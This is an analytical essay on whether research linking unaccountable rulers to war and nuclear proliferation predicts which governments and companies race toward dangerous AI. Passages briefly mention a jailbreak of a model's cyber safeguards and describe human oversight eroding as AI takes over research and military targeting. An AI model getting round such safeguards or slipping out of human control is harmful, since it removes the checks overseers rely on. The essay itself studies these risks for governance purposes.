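# How decisions to race toward dangerous AI differ from decisions to start wars

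## What the research on war and bomb programs found

Political scientists have long asked whether a country's domestic institutions affect how readily it fights abroad. Over the past quarter-century, many have concluded that rulers whom nobody at home can punish start more military disputes than other leaders do and try to build nuclear weapons more often. Governments and companies are now competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, some of which could cause society-wide harm, and a competitor in a hurry may skimp on safety work. Should we expect unchecked rulers to race harder toward dangerous AI too?

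No published study appears to have compared how different kinds of government push AI forward to test whether the findings on war and bomb programs apply to it. Any answer is therefore an inference from those findings and depends on why they hold. A dictator may order an invasion for reasons that don't apply to AI, which advances in small steps, earns money and is largely under private control.

### Which governments start military disputes

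For a long time, research on regimes and war mostly compared democracies with all other governments. Barbara Geddes, a political scientist who studies authoritarian rule, gave other researchers a way to compare dictatorships with one another. She gathered data on whether high office in each dictatorship depends on the leader's favor, who controls the security forces, and whether the party leadership has real power or only approves the leader's decisions. She sorted the dictatorships into military, personalist and single-party regimes, and hybrids of these.

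Early work with Geddes's data by Mark Peceny and colleagues suggested that single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships and that personalist regimes were more prone to conflict. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler, 2004) then examined who starts disputes against whom across all of her regime types. Single-party regimes started fewer disputes against many of the other types and were less often targets. Personalist regimes were more likely both to start disputes and to be targets. Peceny and Butler thought "selectorate" theory was useful for understanding this pattern. The theory holds that a leader's conduct depends on the size of the group he needs to stay in power, relative to the pool of people he could draw it from.

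*Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012) focuses on leaders' accountability. It sorts autocracies into four types by whether insiders can punish the leader and whether civilians or soldiers rule. The names of the types come from earlier work by the political scientists Brian Lai and Dan Slater, and the regime measures rest on Geddes's raw data, which cover 1946 to 1999. Each observation covers one state facing one other state in a given year. The outcome is whether that state initiated a dispute with the other, meaning it was the first to threaten, display or use military force. Many of these disputes never come near war.

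| | No group can reliably punish the leader | Regime insiders can punish the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilians rule** | Boss | Machine |
| **Soldiers rule** | Strongman | Junta |

Bosses and strongmen run personalist regimes, autocracies in which one ruler controls appointments, policy and the security services, and no body can reliably punish him. Machines and juntas are institutionalized regimes, as are democracies, because in each of them some group (voters, a party, a council of officers) can restrain or remove the leader. Weeks expected strongmen to be the most belligerent, followed closely by bosses, then juntas, then machines. She found that autocracies differ greatly in how often they start disputes. Her most striking result was that machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

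Weeks's explanation depends on the domestic audience, the people inside a state who can punish its leader for a decision. A party boss is careful because his colleagues may vote him out if he blunders into a losing fight. A junta's leader also answers to colleagues, but they are officers, and she thinks officers are more likely than civilians to see the status quo as threatening and force as effective. A personalist ruler answers to nobody, and the way such men reach power tends to favor the ambitious and the violent.

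*Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim 2016) seriously challenges the idea that military rule makes states more aggressive. A country with a hostile neighbor and a contested border builds a large army, which is well placed to seize power, and the same border gives the country reasons to fight. Military rule and aggression could therefore occur together without either causing the other. Kim found that military rule is more likely to emerge and last in states under territorial threat, and that its statistical link with starting disputes disappears after controlling for territorial rivalry. When he split disputes by subject without that control, military regimes looked aggressive only in disputes over territory.

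In Kim's tests, however, civilian personalist regimes were the most belligerent of all, so his criticism doesn't undermine the result that matters most for AI. The same kind of criticism still applies to AI, though. A tense rivalry between great powers might both concentrate authority in one leader and speed up AI development, and an observer could easily conclude that the concentrated authority caused the faster development.

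### Which governments seek the bomb

For years, nuclear weapons looked like an exception, because many studies found that regime type made little or no difference to whether a state sought them. A few scholars suspected that democracy might encourage states to seek the bomb, since it has often been popular with the public in Pakistan, France and India. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) separated personalist dictatorships from other autocracies and found them substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than any other kind of regime.

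*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012), the full draft that preceded the article, records whether each country was pursuing nuclear weapons in each year from 1946 to 2009. A country leaves the data once it has them. Scholars disagree about when some programs began and ended, so Way and Weeks ran their tests on two lists of dates, one by Singh and Way and one by Jo and Gartzke. They measured personalism up to 1999 with an index of eight questions drawn from Geddes's data, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether he had created new military units loyal to himself. Stalin and Mao count as personalist on this index, but Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not. For later years, Way and Weeks used an update by Joseph Wright. They left Iran out of the personalist group even under Khomeini, though they acknowledged that many scholars would include him.

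| Result in the 2012 draft | Singh and Way dates | Jo and Gartzke dates |
|---|---|---|
| Personalist regime-years spent pursuing the bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| Same share for all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuit, personalist against others (relevant countries only) | about 5 to 1 | about 6 to 1 |
| Yearly risk of starting a program, personalist against others | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |
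| Program starts in the data | 17 | 15 |

The odds come from models that count every year of pursuit, so a slow program weighs more than a quick one. Libya, on the Singh and Way dates, pursued nuclear weapons from 1970 to 2003 without getting them. Because personalist regimes may be bad at demanding technical projects, which would prolong their programs, Way and Weeks also estimated the yearly risk that a country without a previous program would start one. This risk reflects the decision to start a program much more closely. The effect of regime type on it is smaller, though still large, and less certain. There were few starts, so the p-values (the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if regime type made no difference) run from 0.023 to 0.089, and some miss the usual 0.05 threshold.

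Way and Weeks attribute the earlier null results partly to lumping all autocracies together and partly to the choice of control variables. Many studies had controlled for a country's alliances or its history of conflict, which regime type itself helps to shape. Doing so hides part of the effect of regime type, just as comparing only people in the same occupation would understate the effect of education on earnings. Way and Weeks preferred to measure external danger by the number of a country's land borders, because regime type doesn't determine that number. The estimate for personalism did not shrink when they used measures of enduring rivalry instead, and it did not disappear when they dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya in turn. Autocracies that were not personalist did not differ significantly from democracies, which fits what Weeks had found for machines.

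These are differences in rates, and other kinds of regimes have also built nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France were all democracies when they acquired theirs.

### Why unchecked rulers behave differently

Personalist rulers differ from other leaders in at least five ways, and a single coefficient on "personalism" combines their effects. Applying the research to AI requires separating these differences, because they may not all affect decisions about AI.

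Weak domestic punishment is the most general explanation. A leader who expects to keep his post after a failure has less reason to avoid the gamble. Building a bomb takes years of spending and often brings sanctions, so most leaders need the lasting consent of their supporters, but a personalist ruler can do without it. Way and Weeks cite North Korea, which put large sums into its program while many of its people starved. By one estimate, it was still spending nearly 2 percent of its national income on nuclear weapons around 2011. They also note a finding that fits this account less well. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that sanctions destabilize personalist dictators more than single-party or military rulers, so someone can evidently punish personalrulers even if no party committee can.

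The kind of person who ends up in charge may matter as much as the checks on him. Seizing and holding a state single-handed takes an unusual appetite for risk, which may also show in foreign policy. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2014) argues that revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power and often leave personalist dictatorships behind. In a 2015 post on Arms Control Wonk, a blog about weapons policy, two researchers reported that leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion were five times more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than similar leaders who had not. Because a former rebel can govern through a strong party or an elected parliament, this evidence helps to separate the effect of the leader from that of the regime.

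Poor advice is harder to document. Personalist dictators give high office to relatives, cronies, or people too weak to replace them, and they punish dissent, so they probably hear less bad news about their plans. Way and Weeks describe these habits in detail, but use them to explain why the regimes last and why their armies fight badly. They describe how Saddam Hussein, fearing a coup, restricted communication even between his senior officers until his commanders could barely plan or train. It is plausible that such habits also lead rulers to misjudge decisions, but Way and Weeks do not test this statistically.

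The same fear of overthrow that handicaps dictators also gives them a motive to seek nuclear weapons, and this motive is the most distinctive part of the nuclear argument. A dictator who distrusts his generals cannot safely build a strong conventional army, because it might turn on him. A nuclear program puts military power in the hands of scientists, who command no troops, and the finished weapon deters foreigners from removing him. Lai and Slater proposed a related idea about war, that insecure military rulers start conflicts to rally support at home. Weeks doubted that this explains much, because domestic crises serious enough to tempt a leader in this way are too rare to explain a regime's overall record.

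The last candidate is the leader's fate after defeat. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans argued that a leader who expects prison or death on losing office will try harder to keep it, and so will refuse concessions that might have kept the peace. They found that military dictators and monarchs meet worse fates than civilian dictators. Kim points out that their claim covers involvement in war but not who starts it. In his own tests of which regimes start wars, monarchies were the least likely to do so.

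This last argument is in tension with the first. If weak punishment makes leaders take more risks, heavier punishment should make them more careful, yet in Debs and Goemans's account the leaders with the most to fear are the least willing to compromise. Both arguments can be right if timing matters. Fear of losing his post may keep a leader from gambling in the first place, but once he is in trouble, he may think that compromise would not save him. Still, the rule that more accountability means less war is too simple to apply to AI or anything else.

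### What counts as racing

Racing here means advancing AI capability faster, or with less safety work, than an actor would choose if it had no rivals. Ordinary investment in AI, however large, doesn't count, such as when a company builds a data center because customers will pay for the computing, or a government funds AI research to improve its hospitals. The company races if it drops a month of safety tests because a competitor is about to release a similar system, and the government races if it waives a safety rule for fear that another country will get ahead.

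Under this definition, heavy spending does not by itself show that anyone is racing, which makes racing hard to measure. A developer with no rivals could also be dangerously reckless without being in a race. The definition does not depend on motive, so an actor may race out of ambition, or reluctantly because it fears what a rival would do with a lead.

Academic writers tend to avoid calling AI competition an "arms race". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The review found broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon. Many of the works prefer "technology race", while allowing that military uses of AI could set off a separate arms race. The choice of term affects the analysis. Stafford and colleagues,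 in one of the works Hatz covers, modeled AI competition by combining the security dilemma between nuclear rivals with the uncertainty and first-mover rewards of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can increase the overall danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics have told scholars many times that AI and nuclear weapons are too unlike for one to teach much about the other. Hatz collects the objections:

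- Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the economy.
- AI is digital and hard to detect, so outsiders have trouble monitoring it.
- Private companies dominate AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on.
- Experts and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event has settled the matter as Hiroshima did for the bomb.
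- AI develops quickly and along an uncertain path.

Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. In her reading, much of the literature uses the nuclear case in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. The case provides terms, such as deterrence and stability, for describing exactly how the situations differ, and examples of what has failed before. It is also a reminder to policymakers that governments once took drastic proposals seriously, including the plan the United States presented to the United Nations after 1945 to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. She argues that policymakers learn something even when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

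Hatz's defense is persuasive for designing policy, but a causal claim needs more. The claim that unchecked rulers will race harder because they sought the bomb more often is a prediction about behavior. However useful the vocabulary, that prediction fails if the cause of their bomb-seeking is missing in the case of AI. The research on regimes does avoid one weakness that scholars in her review admit to. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the attempts to bring the bomb under international control, warned that they were reasoning from a single case. Way and Weeks had up to 188 countries and nearly 8,000 country-years, although those years held only 15 to 17 program starts. Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review into four problem areas, and none concerns which kinds of government compete hardest, so the two bodies of research have had little to do with each other.

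### Testing a mechanism

A mechanism found in war or proliferation transfers to AI racing if it also works there, in the same direction. Asking three questions about each mechanism can show whether it does.

All five explanations describe a ruler who orders an attack or authorizes a bomb program, so whether they apply to AI depends partly on whether anyone in AI development makes a comparable choice. A head of government might decide how fast an AI system advances, or a chief executive with no army and no fear of a coup might. The pace might also result from many small decisions, without anyone having chosen it.

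People with the power to punish a leader may have different incentives in an AI race than in a war. Party elders restrain a belligerent leader because a lost war would hurt them too. But shareholders who profit from a faster release, or voters who like AI's effect on their wages, could well want development to go faster. They would then use their power to punish delay, which would speed up the race.

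Evidence of the mechanism may be harder to find in AI development than in war. Scholars of conflict can count disputes because threats and troop movements usually leave a dated public record. A decision to shorten a round of safety tests may leave only an internal memo, and a decision that nobody formally made may leave no written record.

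## Who decides how fast AI advances

Research on war usually treats the head of government as the person who decides whether to start one. Ministers and generals may pressure the leader, but an army rarely invades without the leader's consent. No single person has comparable control over how fast AI advances. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, the pace depends on a handful of companies, the firms that finance and supply them, and officials who mostly react to what the companies do.

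### Companies, investors and suppliers

Most frontier developers, the organizations that train the most capable AI models, are private companies. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms worldwide built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Inside a company, the chief executive and a few senior colleagues decide how much computing power to give the next model, how long to test it and when to release it. The board of directors usually leaves these decisions to them, although it can dismiss the chief executive.

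Outsiders can slow these executives down or speed them up. Investors may refuse to pay for the next data center or insist on faster growth. Chipmakers and cloud companies decide who gets scarce chips and computing power. A business partner may also be a competitor. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX also owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude.

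### Why companies would hurry without a foreign rival

Developers earn money from better models, and they and their suppliers have spent heavily in the hope of earning much more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Revenue is growing too. Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

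The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years and borrow a rising share of it. To give investors a 10 percent return on the higher sum, the companies would need $900 billion of profit a year after energy and depreciation, which he thinks would take $2.7 trillion of revenue. He doubts that they can earn so much. Even so, a company that has already built the data centers has a strong reason to release its next model soon, because its chips lose value in the meantime.

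A race requires competitors, but they can all be in the same country. A developer that adds two months of safety tests may lose customers to a company in the same city. If China stopped developing AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing for the same customers.

Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between the United States and China and one between about five companies ("perhaps just two" and at most a dozen). He hopes that an arms control agreement between the two countries would also make the companies less ruthless. The companies might lose their best argument against regulation, but they would still race each other unless the agreement also bound them.

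Nuclear weapons programs lacked AI's commercial appeal. Their only customer was the state that ordered them. DuPont, which built the American plutonium works at Hanford during the Second World War, agreed to a fee of one dollar on top of its costs. A nuclear program therefore continued only while a government was willing to pay for it. A personalist ruler's power to make unwilling supporters bear that cost matters less for AI, because many of the people who might otherwise object make money from it.

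It is also harder to stop the dangerous part of AI while keeping the profitable part. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade. AI has no comparable dividing line. A model that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

### What governments can do

Governments don't need to own a developer to affect its pace. The United States has at least six means of doing so:

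- Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats the controls of October 2022 as the turning point, because they aimed directly at the computing power behind frontier models.
- American cloud companies must obey American law even when their data centers are abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, suggests that this may be Washington's most far-reaching lever over foreign AI after chip controls.
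- Procurement rewards cooperative developers and punishes others. In March 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* traces the quarrel to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.
- Licensing could make a release depend on official approval. Washington has preferred a voluntary system: on June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order asking some developers to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release.
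- Emergency powers let a president direct private industry. In 2023 President Biden used one such law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in 2025.
- Data centers need land, power and permits. Ferguson cites a count by Data Center Watch that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. The White House has meanwhile asked Congress to speed up federal permits.

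Several of these levers can speed up development as well as slow it. Ferguson's account of the June 2 order shows that the administration leaned toward speed. Trump had postponed an earlier version in May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Ten days after signing the weaker order, the same administration forced two of the country's most capable models off the market. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its restricted Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a directive received on June 12 barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.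 A Mondaq legal analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of American export control powers against a particular frontier model.

The government feared a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found the flaw. After talks with Anthropic, the Commerce Department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the export controls on both models on June 30. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to a similar request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

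The suspension is strong evidence, at least for models already on sale, against Ferguson's June 2 claim that a regulator could no more restrain the leading companies than the FBI could restrain the Mafia in the 1950s. But officials were reacting to a product that Anthropic had chosen to train and release. Their order dealt with who could use it and did not forbid Anthropic to train a more capable successor. A head of government decides whether to start a war, whereas here the government stepped in only after a company had made most of the choices.

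### Whether Beijing is racing

Many American officials and executives believe that China is racing the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled people at most cognitive tasks, or to superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In a 2017 plan, China's government set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have spoken of pursuing AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons.

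The opposing evidence is more specific to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI. The plan is mainly about spreading AI through existing industries. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also hasn't moved to pool the country's computing power, which, according to the article, any serious state effort to build AGI would require. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

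Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Their judgment is limited to what China does in public, and they warn that Beijing may feel forced to race if the American belief in a race takes hold.

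The chip shortage makes Chinese intentions hard to read. *U.S. Technological Containment* describes how American controls made advanced computing more expensive and harder to get in China, where developers turned to models that need less of it. A government that wanted superintelligence but couldn't get the chips might behave much like one that didn't want it. China could also be racing to build up its domestic chip industry because of American pressure, without aiming at superintelligence. On the public evidence, Rendall and colleagues are probably right about the narrower claim.

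If unchecked rulers race hardest, China would be a likely place to see it. Xi Jinping faces weaker domestic checks than any American president, and the national legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2018. Yet his government has apparently not launched a crash program for superintelligence. This is weak evidence against applying the war findings directly to AI, because it is only one case and the chip shortage could also explain it.

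### How companies promote the idea of a race

American technology companies have done much to spread the belief that China is racing. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, traces the companies' role and treats them as power brokers between the two countries. The Transformer article, written by one of the co-authors and drawing on the same research, describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's second inauguration to tell him that America "Must Win the AI War". According to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI version of the Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

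Companies also use the same argument against regulation. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made similar appeals to national security or global competition in their submissions to the White House as it drafted its AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls talk of an arms race a "critical asset" for American companies because it wins them government support.

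Some of these executives are surely sincere, and their claims can be true even when they are self-interested. They also draw opposite conclusions about chip exports. Anthropic wants tighter controls so that China falls further behind, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them. Rendall and colleagues compare this to older cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. With AI, the companies that would race supply much of the evidence that a race is necessary, and a president may struggle to check that evidence even if voters can punish him.

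### Whether founders resemble unchecked rulers

On paper, some technology companies look like personalist regimes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, so other shareholders cannot remove him however badly a decision turns out. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Alphabet in much the same way, although neither runs it day to day. OpenAI's founders tried to avoid this by putting the company under a nonprofit board, and Anthropic tried to avoid it by giving a trust with a public mission the power to choose most of its directors.

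In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor and main cloud supplier, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Altman survived his dismissal because the people with the most power over OpenAI took his side, whereas a personalist ruler survives because nobody can punish him. In that respect, Altman was more like a party leader with a loyal central committee than a dictator. Many of his supporters held stakes whose value depended on the company's growth, which gave them a financial interest in moving quickly. However, the crisis wasn't clearly a dispute over speed. According to OpenAI's summary of a later law firm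 review, concerns about safety or the pace of development did not cause the dismissal.

Economists have studied whether powerful chief executives take more risks, and their results only partly match those for dictators. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate identified overconfident chief executives by their habit of keeping stock options when cashing them in would have been safer. The odds that these executives would buy another company were 65 percent higher than for other chief executives, which fits the idea that the kind of person in charge matters.

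Weak shareholder oversight may have the opposite effect, leading managers to take fewer risks. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones when American state laws protected their companies from hostile takeovers. Shareholders who spread their money over many companies can absorb a loss at one of them, whereas a manager has only one job and so has more reason to avoid risk.

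Neither study concerns AI, and a founder who wants to make history may not want a quiet life. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a founder with a majority of the votes will race harder than a chief executive who must satisfy investors each quarter. Such a founder could delay a release even if ordinary shareholders demanded it.

Founders also differ from dictators in more basic ways. They have no police, their engineers can resign, and their customers can leave. A government can also overrule them, as Anthropic's management found in June. A founder who loses his post usually remains rich, whereas a fallen dictator may go to prison or be killed.

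### What changes if the state takes control

Some of the mechanisms found in research on war are absent when private companies own the AI, and others work differently. All of them could operate again if a head of government took charge, either through a national AI project or by directing private companies. The entries below are inferences.

| Mechanism | Under private ownership | Under state control |
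|---|---|---|
| Weak punishment for failure | Present at founder-controlled companies, but may encourage caution | A ruler can again gamble with little fear for his post |
| Risk-taking leaders | Founders may also have an unusual appetite for risk | The ruler's own character matters |
| Poor advice | Possible wherever staff fear the founder | Likely in personalist regimes, especially if the work is secret |
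| Fear of a coup | Absent, because executives command no troops | A ruler may want AI that makes him less dependent on his officers |
| Harsh fate after losing office | Mostly absent | Present for rulers who expect prison or death |

Fear of a coup would change the most, because it has no counterpart in a company. A ruler who distrusts his generals might value AI even more than nuclear weapons, because he could also use it to monitor the generals.

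Who can give an AI developer orders matters more than who legally owns it. A president can use contracts, export licenses and emergency powers to push a private developer toward a project it would not have chosen, so the strength of domestic checks on the president still matters. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk in two courts. An appeals court refused to suspend the label, but a federal judge paused it while one of the suits continued. In a personalist regime, a company that refused the military would be unlikely to get such relief from a court.

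## Moments in AI development that resemble a decision for war

Saddam Hussein ordered the invasion of Kuwait, and Iraqi troops crossed the border in the early hours of August 2, 1990. A researcher can date the invasion, name the man responsible and ask what he knew at the time. AI development rarely has such a clear moment of decision. A developer trains a model, improves it over months of further training, connects it to new tools and gives it to one group of users after another. Each step adds a little capability, and the developer often learns how much only by testing the model afterwards.

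Developers don't agree on how to measure progress. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each set level of capability. OpenAI wants to define those levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that different companies' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

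### Whether there is a race to win

Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that AI has no finish line, although officials who say America must beat China usually imagine one. The space race had one because only one country could be first to put people on the Moon. A country that leads in AI has to keep working to stay ahead, because its rivals keep improving their own systems. Arbel and Tokson think it could win for good only by using its lead to cripple its rival permanently, either by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation.

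They also argue that a leader's progress helps its rivals. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, but competitors could see from its release in September 2024 that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Rivals can also train their models on a leader's output, and Anthropic says that three Chinese developers did so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A few technologies have remained hard to copy for decades, including stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to the need for factories, capital and practical know-how, which are much harder to copy than software.

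Arbel and Tokson's argument is weakest if AI systems begin to improve themselves, because the first country to reach that stage might pull further ahead every month. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, so that a rival would catch up once its own systems reached the same stage. Their forecast may be right, but a president who doubted it would still have a reason to hurry.

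Developers can race even if nobody can ever win, since fear of a competitor may lead them to cut safety tests. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race may cause one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat.

Nuclear weapons development also had no clear end point. After the first American test in 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and missile submarines, and for decades neither felt safe enough to stop. The start of a bomb program can also be unclear, since a country may acquire much of the technology before anyone decides to build a weapon. Way and Weeks still found the same pattern with both of their lists of dates, so gradual progress doesn't by itself prevent their findings from applying to AI. It matters more whether somebody has to approve a step before it can happen.

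### Steps that need someone's approval

A decision point is a moment when a step in AI development can happen only if an identifiable person or body approves it. Six steps could qualify, although one of them may often happen without formal approval.

| Step | Who decides | What they know beforehand | Whether they can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding a national AI project | Head of government, with the legislature where it controls the money | Intelligence on rivals' plans, which may be poor | They can cut the funding, but a rival may already have responded |
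| Starting an unusually large training run | Company executives | The cost, and rough forecasts of what the model will be able to do | Yes, by stopping the run or locking the model away |
| Releasing a model past a stated danger threshold | Chief executive, whom a board may overrule | Test results, mostly from the company itself | They can withdraw access but cannot undo harm |
| Handing AI research to AI systems | Research managers, often a little at a time | Measures of research speed, which lag behind events | In principle, but at a growing cost |
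| Giving AI military authority | Head of government, defense minister or commanders | Trials, which cannot fully reproduce a war | They can revoke the authority but cannot recall a strike |
| Attacking a rival's AI program | Head of government | Intelligence on the target, and guesses about retaliation | No |

Starting a large training run looks a little like mobilizing an army, because executives commit enormous resources on a particular day. But they don't attack anyone by doing so, and they can stop. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, OpenAI can halt the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of a stop command.

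Executives must approve a training run before they know what the model will be able to do, so their better-informed choices come later. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's models must now pass one safety review before employees use them for practical work and another before they go to outside users. These reviews are better candidates for study than the start of training, if the company discloses when they took place and who approved the result.

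Handing AI research to AI systems is the step most likely to happen without anyone deciding on it. Engineers let a model write some of the code, then run the experiments, then propose new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for self-improvement, called Critical, that can be met by either of two tests. The first is met if an AI agent outperforms human research scientists, and the second if a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. However, managers relying on the second test would learn that they had passed the threshold only months after doing so.

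Governments face a similar problem when they give AI military authority. Software may at first suggest targets for officers to check. If it suggests targets faster than officers can check them, their approval becomes a formality, although nobody has ordered them to stop deciding. Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. They also quote Hegseth, the US defense secretary, who ordered the military to build AI into a variety of its systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't always act as people intend.

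Giving an AI military authority resembles ordering an attack more closely than training or releasing a model does. The people who command the armed forces make the decision, and it concerns the use of force. A ruler who feared a coup would have a further reason to do this, since he could depend less on his officers, although he would still have to trust whoever controlled the AI.

### The proposed Manhattan Project for AGI

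In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed the closest AI equivalent yet to the US atomic bomb program. Its top recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

A government founding such a program would decide, on a recorded date, to spend public money on a dangerous technology because of a foreign rival. Way and Weeks studied very similar decisions. A president would need Congress to fund the program, whereas a personalist ruler could order one without asking anyone who could refuse. If their findings apply to AI at all, they should apply to this decision.

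The decision would depend heavily on what leaders believed about China. Mateusz, a researcher writing for the think tank Convergence Analysis, cites journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission gave no evidence that Beijing was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. He warns that an American project might provoke China into starting its own or, in an extreme case, attacking before the Americans finished. Congress could later cancel the American project, but by then a Chinese one might have its own supporters and budget.

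The Trump administration described AI development as a race but relied heavily on private developers. Within days of returning to office in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to change policies that might hold AI back. In July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". According to Arbel and Tokson, the plan's main goal is global dominance, and it calls for less regulation.

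In November 2025, Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but its goal is to speed up scientific discovery, not to acquire AGI. Neither the plan nor the mission is the program the commission proposed.

A researcher trying to date an American decision to race would have at least three candidates from 2025 alone, none clearly right. Each changed what agencies or companies could do but did not commit the country to building a particular system. The findings about war would fit AI much better if Congress had followed the commission's advice.

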